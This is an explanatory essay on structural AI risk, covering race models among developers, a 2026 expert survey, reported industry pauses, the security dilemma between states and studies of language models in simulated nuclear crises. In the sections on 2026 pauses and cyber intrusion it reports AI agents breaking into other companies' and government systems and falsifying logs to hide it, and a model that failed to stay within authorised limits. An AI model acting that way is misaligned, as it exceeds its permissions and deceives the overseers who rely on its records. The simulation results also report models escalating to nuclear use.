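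Dafoe thinks people can use more than one perspective. Even someone who worries most about superintelligence has reason to study the economic and political conditions in which developers will build it. He likens this to cancer prevention, where reducing smoking can do more good than investing in chemotherapy. The ecology and general purpose technology perspectives make the aggregation premise more doubtful, but they don't disprove it. Electricity, for example, also changed society in ways nobody controlled, and most people are glad to have it.

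### Overlap, blame and mixed causes

Accidents, misuse and structural risks overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, describes structure as a perspective on any risk, not as a separate list of risks. For example, a researcher might publish a language model to advance her career, and a propagandist might then use it to produce false stories. The researcher's incentives and the propagandist's malice both contribute to the harm, so it makes little sense to classify it as only misuse or only structural.

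In the comments on the post, one reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers probably knew that turning off the brake would make the car less safe. Clarke replied that the crash could partly be described as an accident but also had structural causes, and that malice, incompetence and incentives often mix. A rule for sorting risks by what "mostly" caused them would be unclear, because nobody has said what "mostly" means.

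Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, and compares it to climate change. Calling such a catastrophe an accident would suggest that nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it misuse would suggest that someone wanted it, but Krueger expects neither to be true. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Legal categories for such cases include recklessness, in which a person knowingly takes a risk, and negligence, in which a person should have known about it.

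Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied that "structural" can excuse people more than "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like one for which no person or organisation is to blame. Krueger called this a good point about how the argument sounds, but he worried that "accident" would make people think developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

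Shah and Krueger can both be right, because who deserves blame and what would reduce a risk are separate questions. A court could find an engineer negligent for turning off an emergency brake, and a regulator could still require every firm to leave its brakes on. Safe tools and rational use can also fall short even when someone is to blame, because a rational user can be culpable. An engineer who protects his job by endangering strangers may be both. The threat of punishment might make his choice irrational, but then preventing the harm would depend on the law.

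Some cases also seem to fit neither older category. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, imagined two countries at war, each of which tells a powerful AI system to help it win. Both systems obey, and their combined actions kill everyone. Nobody wanted this result, even though neither system does anything its designers ruled out and neither country need be a "bad actor".

Despite these objections, looking at structural causes still offers a way to compare remedies. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Those questions can have useful answers even if nobody can say what fraction of all AI risk is structural.

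The categories also affect who works on what. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need, and say that the groups overlap. They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to provide. The list of risks in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, is also not designed to cover structural risks. A company could therefore pass a thorough audit while its products worsened everyone else's incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a category of systemic risks, but defines it by AI's widespread deployment across society and the economy, so a harm can belong there without passing the one-agent test.

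### How 272 experts rate competition and governance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how seriously specialists take these risks. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

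Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk in their field could cause over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states race each other and so release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, its average severity is 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 21 per cent for each of the other two.

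Governance failure covers rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI. It was not among the five most severe risks, though Saeri and colleagues report a 14 to 17 per cent chance of catastrophe from it and from competitive dynamics. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, neither was among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts.

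The experts also judged that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable across the 24 risks, but that developers and governance bodies were the most responsible for preventing harm. If they are right, the people who make the important decisions often aren't the ones who suffer most of the harm, as one would expect where there are large externalities.

In a second scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics then falls to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. That figure applies only if they make those efforts, and competition may stop them. The scenario's description was also deliberately brief, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

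The ratings don't separate structural risks cleanly from the rest. One expert raised the scores for competitive dynamics after considering that many severe scenarios begin with developers cutting corners. Another included the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot in that category, reasoning that competition encourages developers to keep users engaged. Someone else could reasonably classify the same death under unsafe use or a faulty product.

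There are also reasons to doubt the percentages. Only 68 experts rated competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Even with the extra efforts, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, were rated at least 5 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, and it is hard to believe that every one of them is that likely to do so. The ratings are better evidence of what worries these experts than of how likely a catastrophe is. Even the order of the risks is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6 per cent) overlaps with the interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 per cent).

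## Competition among AI developers over speed and safety

The experts who rated competitive dynamics as so severe had in mind developers who race each other and release unsafe systems. Even developers who all want safe systems may provide too little safety, because much of what each gains by hurrying is its rivals' loss.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose two developers compete for a contract worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends 30 and the other 10, the first has a three-in-four chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how firms compete for government favours.

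If both developers spend 25, each wins half the time and expects 50 − 25, or 25. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Raising it to 30 would yield about 54.5 − 30, or 24.5, and cutting it to 20 would yield about 24.4. Both would be better off if each spent only 5, since the odds would still be even and each would expect 45. But then either could raise its spending to 17 and expect about 60, so the restraint would not last without enforcement.

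The same reasoning applies to any number of rivals. If a developer spends *x* and its rivals spend *y* in total, each extra unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 100*y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)². The developer stops adding spending when this equals 1. With *n* identical developers, each therefore spends 100(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*². Five developers spend 16 each, or 80 in total, and each expects a net gain of 20 − 16 = 4.

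Developers competing for a contract can give up things other than money. One might skip testing that it values at 25 in order to move faster. If its rival does the same, both lose testing they wanted and neither is more likely to win the contract.

Each developer gives up less safety in a race of five than in a race of two, although the total given up is larger. If only the winner's system can do damage, this contest gives no reason to think that a race with more developers is more dangerous. That conclusion changes when a developer suffers the consequences of its haste only if it wins.

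### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses four quantities to model a race to build the first very powerful AI.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
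- *e* is enmity. At 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *µ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse* ÷ *µ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the cost is *ε* ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

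*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams does not change what each team gains by cutting safety, but it makes each team less likely to win and so less likely to face the consequences of its own cut. With *µ* at 2 and enmity (*e*) at 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and so run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20 per cent.

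More information can also make the race more dangerous. For the same values of *µ* and *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability cut corners on safety when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. If its lead is 0.2 and the enmity between teams is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which is the lead divided by the enmity. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader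 still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.2, which makes its victory much more dangerous.

Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the risk is usually lower when rivals' capabilities are public than when they are private, because rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in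 which the top score always wins.

### What happens when rivals can wait

A developer can also hold a system back until it understands the system better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, includes this option in a model of two states, though firms face a similar choice. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

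In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, one player leads, the other lags, and the enmity between them is fairly low. If the most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a player deploys it, both can be willing to wait. Below about 17 per cent, neither waits. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore start a race that the higher risk had prevented. Once both players would deploy anyway, further safety advances reduce the overall risk.

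Firms may use a safety breakthrough to build more capable systems at the same risk as before, which cancels out its benefit. Researchers call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which this happens, but calls an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. Firms that already build the most capable systems can have little room to trade extra safety for performance, so breakthroughs help most at those firms.

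According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard in a technology race that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable and hostile laggard gambles on using it while still behind. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can compete with a version of the technology that it understands better.

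Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse when capabilities are public, because the leader cuts safety for fear of being overtaken by a close second team. A close race is therefore worse in some models but not in others. Enmity never makes a race safer in any of them, so reducing it is a safer choice than trying to widen or close the gap between rivals.

They also assume that finishing first brings a large reward. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages may often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line.

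### Whether competition or externalities are to blame

A critic commenting on Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance objected that competition often makes products safer. Buyers pay more for safe cars and baby products, so manufacturers advertise safety. Competition reduces safety mainly when buyers think an improvement is not worth its price. Another reader mentioned seat belts, which carmakers took decades to fit as standard. The critic replied that when Ford offered them for $27, only 2 per cent of its buyers took the option. Most Americans did not wear belts until decades after they became mandatory equipment.

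The critic did expect competition to make AI less safe, but blamed externalities. An unsafe AI system endangers people who neither built nor bought it, so their losses do not reduce its sales. The critic thought AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

Dafoe answered that he had meant the developer's own safety, and perhaps the world's, rather than the customer's, and specifically the part of safety that does not help a developer win. As competition grows more intense, some rivals drop out, and those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else they value. This pressure is greatest when rivals are level and effort makes a large difference, and weak when luck decides the result or one rival is far ahead. Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse, but Dafoe thought the problem could arise without it. He gave the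 example of an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, so the bidders waste resources even though no outsider is hurt.

A small example supports him. Two developers compete for a prize of 100. If only one hurries, that developer wins. Otherwise, they have equal chances. Hurrying creates a risk of accidents that costs the developer who hurries 20 and harms nobody else.

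- If both are careful, each expects 50.
- If one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing.
- If both hurry, each expects 30.

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each loses 20. Making developers liable for accidents would not help, because they already bear the full loss. Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a version of their model where an accident harms mainly the state that caused it. They mention that aviation accidents killed over 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets.

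The critic could reply that this is still an externality, since each developer's haste deprives its rival of the prize, and Dafoe said so himself. Dafoe is right that a race can damage safety without endangering outsiders, but the critic is right that some loss must fall on someone other than the decision-maker. In an ordinary market, a firm that takes a rival's customer usually gives the customer something better. A race is wasteful to the extent that haste only changes who gets the prize. If customers in the example gained 60 from having the product sooner, that gain would outweigh the developers' combined loss of 40.

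Part of Dafoe's claim is also true almost by definition, because if safety means whatever does not help a developer win, strong competition will naturally reduce it. How much of safety fits that description depends on whether buyers can recognise a safe system and will pay for it. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can recognise one, because even specialists find complex models hard to assess. Accidents would reveal unsafe systems, but perhaps only after irreversible harm. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Askell and colleagues think established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

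The critic has the stronger case on the practical question, because the risks that make an AI race everyone's concern are the ones that fall on outsiders. But Dafoe's point means that a remedy for externalities can only do so much, since developers who had to pay for all the harm they caused would still have some reason to hurry.

### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is trust, meaning each developer's confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs, and the earlier assurance game between Ames and Birch can illustrate them. In that game, Ames would test only if it thought Birch was more than 50 per cent likely to test. Any one of the following changes lowers that threshold to 33 per cent.

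| Factor | Change in the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Shared upside | Testing together pays 4 instead of 3 |
| Low exposure | Testing alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 |
| Low advantage | Shipping alone pays 1 instead of 2 |
| Shared downside | Shipping together pays 0.5 instead of 1 |

A half-point change to exposure or the shared downside has as much effect as a full-point change to the other two. When Ames doubts Birch, it gives more weight to the cases in which Birch ships. A developer that distrusts its rivals may therefore care more about what happens if it slows down alone than about the rewards of a joint slowdown.

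When a developer shows more trust in a rival, the rival has a reason to return it, and suspicion is returned in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers be open about their intentions and conduct. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Such a promise, if believed, reduces what a careful rival stands to lose.

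### How developers behaved in 2026

Anthropic's February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy fits the race models well. The policy is the company's own set of rules on the safeguards that more capable models require. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety likewise depends on its lead when developers know each other's capabilities.

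In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge could make coordination much easier if the developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they could all sincerely sign the statement and still race.

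OpenAI's conduct is harder to fit to a simple race model, in which hurrying is always best. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, argued that AI development has this structure and that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize". Within eight months, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it again paused work on its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It then shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters'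 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A richer model can allow for these pauses. When a company's agents break into someone else's computers, it risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it bears some of the harm itself. The critic of Dafoe's essay would expect the company to become more careful. Stafford and colleagues would also expect rivals to wait if their best systems looked dangerous enough. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. He compared this to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down behind a safety car, though AI developers had no official to order a slowdown.

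The pauses were also short. By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*. OpenAI may have fixed the faults it had found or felt unable to wait any longer, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Developers can evidently delay for weeks, but giving up a whole generation of models while rivals went ahead would be much harder, and these pauses don't show whether any developer would do it.

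### The calls to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A matching promise means that the first company to accept evaluators no longer bears the burden alone. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

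By the end of November, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing that Congress consider independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases, since only a law could bind everyone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence.

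Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first and said no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence against the simple race model than OpenAI's pauses, which followed visible failures. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

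A joint slowdown would need some way for companies to check each other's progress. OpenAI has published figures on how its models have improved in perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed using this measure to pace development. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where teams have no agreement, such figures could make matters worse by showing a leader how close its rivals are. But companies that had agreed on a limit would need the same figures to see whether anyone had broken it.

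### Whether a slowdown serves the incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Ya Libnan quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while makers of small custom models cannot. A $10 million audit would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in sales but would ruin one with $20 million.

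The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and its shareholders would benefit from rules that kept competitors out. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts the valuation at $1.3 trillion.

In the spending contest, each of five rivals expects to gain 4. If a rule removed three of them, the other two would expect 25 each, so they would have reason to support it even if AI were harmless. A developer's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But in the race where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to two also cuts the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. The same rule could therefore protect everyone else even if the incumbents supported it only to enrich themselves, though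 it would leave the industry more concentrated.

Some evidence counts against a purely selfish motive. Anthropic delayed a model for six weeks without any assurance that rivals would do the same, and Amodei's proposals would let the government block Anthropic's releases along with everyone else's. Neither fact rules out self-interest, since a delay that short may cost a rich company little and earn it goodwill.

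Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that impose the same costs on every developer. Lawmakers could answer much of it by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models. Smaller models would then be exempt, though safety advocates have long worried about the ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

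## Rival states and the security dilemma

No legislature can bind rival states the way it can bind AI developers, so a government that only wants to keep what it has must still prepare for neighbours who may want more. AI gives it new ways to prepare, and some of these make its neighbours less safe, even if the tools work perfectly and every government chooses rationally.

### How defence comes to look like a threat

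A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make other states less secure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) noted that householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade already were to the Royal Navy.

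A government's good intentions don't remove the security dilemma, because no government can bind its successors. Its weapons may still be there when a more aggressive leader takes office.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, Russia could attack more easily. If both built, they would spend heavily and their railways would cancel each other out. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

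### When fear makes striking first rational

Two states, Norland and Sudland, must each decide whether to hold back or strike, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one strikes, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 2. Both do best when both hold back, so this is an assurance game.

Let *p* be Norland's estimate of the chance that Sudland will attack.

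- Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average.
- Striking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*.

Striking is better once *p* exceeds one third. Suppose AI helps each state find more of the other's weapons before they can be fired, which raises the value of striking a restrained rival from 3 to 3.5. Striking is then worth 3.5 − 1.5*p*, and the threshold falls to one fifth.

If Norland puts the chance of attack at one in four, holding back is worth 3. Striking used to be worth 2.75 and is now worth 3.125, so Norland strikes. It still prefers peace and has learned nothing about Sudland's intentions. Sudland can do the same calculation, so it has reason to raise its own estimate of the danger.

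A state that can survive a surprise attack has less to fear from waiting. If being struck while restrained has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the original threshold rises from one third to one half. Adding the AI advantage brings it back to one third. Better protection can therefore undo the effect of better targeting. Real leaders, however, have no such table of payoffs and can only guess at *p*.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

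Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The balance between attack and defence affects both arms races and crises. Suppose each state can restore its security by spending 60 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends. An initial increase of $100 million leads to increases of $60 million, $36 million and so on, which shrink towards zero and total about $250 million, including the first. If each state must spend $1.20 for every dollar, the increases keep growing. In a crisis, if existing forces do better by attacking than by waiting, even a peaceful government may attack for fear of being attacked first.

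Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. In 1914 Europe's leaders thought the attacker would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Some defences are easy to recognise. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for any army, including Russia's own, to cross the border by train. Other equipment is ambiguous. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis combined the two factors into four possible worlds.

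| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| **Easy to tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

AI may help attackers more than defenders in some kinds of conflict, and its purpose is often hard to see from outside. A foreign observer who photographs a data centre cannot tell whether the computers inside are finding software flaws to repair or to exploit.

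### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but a state can deter one if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker in return. Submarines are good for this because they are hard to find. Jervis noted that one side's missile submarines do not threaten the other's, so each side can build them without alarming its rival, though equipment for hunting submarines is a threat.

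A peaceful state could give up equipment for hunting submarines, but Jervis argued that it needs to study how this is done to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and that it may need to protect its merchant ships from ordinary attack submarines. A government that knows it would never strike first is also likely to assume that its rival does not feel threatened.

AI can already help analysts search satellite images and sonar recordings. No one knows whether it will let a state track a whole fleet of missile submarines. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, and software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up.

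An attacker would also need to be extremely thorough. Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. There is a 34 per cent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance that any survives falls to 4 per cent. These figures could understate the attacker's chance of destroying all four, because a single breakthrough in sensing might expose them all at once. Britain and France also often have only one missile submarine at sea.

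Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 RAND report that what rivals believe AI can do may matter as much as what it can actually do. A state that wrongly thinks AI can find its submarines might put its other missiles on higher alert, and its rival could take this as preparation for an attack.

### Breaking into a rival's computers

Ben Buchanan applied Jervis's idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). A state that wants warning of cyberattacks may break into its rivals' networks to see what they are planning. The same access could later be used for sabotage, so a government that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack. The intruder can also lose its access overnight if the victim repairs a flaw, which may tempt it to use that access early in a crisis.

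AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and it is unclear which will gain more. A defender can search its own code first, but it must then install the repair on every machine, and an attacker may need only one that the defender missed.

Autonomous agents add the risk of an intrusion that no government ordered. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a rival's military network, the rival might reasonably raise its estimate of *p*.

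The idea that this would lead to war is conjecture. States have hacked each other for decades without starting a war, which suggests that governments can tolerate a lot of intrusion. But most of that experience comes from spying and limited sabotage directed by people, so it is weaker evidence about thousands of AI agents acting at once.

### Weapons that act faster than people

Warships already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors may react too slowly. Automated weapons can make fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen.

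Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to give authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. Rivals' choices could therefore pressure a government to automate even if it would rather keep people in control. Two such governments could each automate out of fear that the other will, like the firms that drop their human checkers to keep up with competitors.

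Losing time to think could be dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic response would have given nobody the chance to doubt it. But the warning system was faulty, so better AI might have prevented the alarm. The systemic risk is that two automated forces, each working as designed, might respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war before either government can intervene. This has not happened, and how likely it is depends on what governments allow the machines to do.

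### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI systems behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

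Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Across 21 games, each model played six against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew that it was unintended.

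| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland in 76 per cent. All-out war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

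GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 per cent when it had a deadline. A test without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained than it was under time pressure.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so mutual restraint was not the best outcome for both, whereas it is for Norland and Sudland. But models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found similar differences in 2025 in tournaments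 of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models tended to cooperate even when it hurt them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version of every scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

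A game contains many decisions, so these rates may not be as far below Payne's as they seem. If each of two sides had a 10 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one side would use one in 96 per cent of 15-turn games. The experiments also differ in their models, rules and options, so neither set of figures can be used to check the other.

The two experiments also can't show how likely AI is to cause a war. The simulated leaders faced no real losses, and neither study had human leaders play the same scenarios for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an earlier simulation of a US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so language models are more likely to affect these decisions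 by drafting the assessments and options that leaders read than by making them.

As evidence about advisers, the results are more relevant to the premise that the tools are reliable than to the security dilemma. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. If a general gets a different recommendation by asking again, the tool is unreliable regardless of what the rival state is doing.

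### Why the danger may be smaller

Better sensing can reassure as well as threaten. If Norland can see that Sudland's bombers are still in their hangars, it may lower its estimate of *p* from one in four to one in ten, which is below both thresholds. Jervis counted warning systems as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. But a system that tracks mobile missile launchers also shows its owner where to aim, so it might reassure that state and frighten the one being watched.

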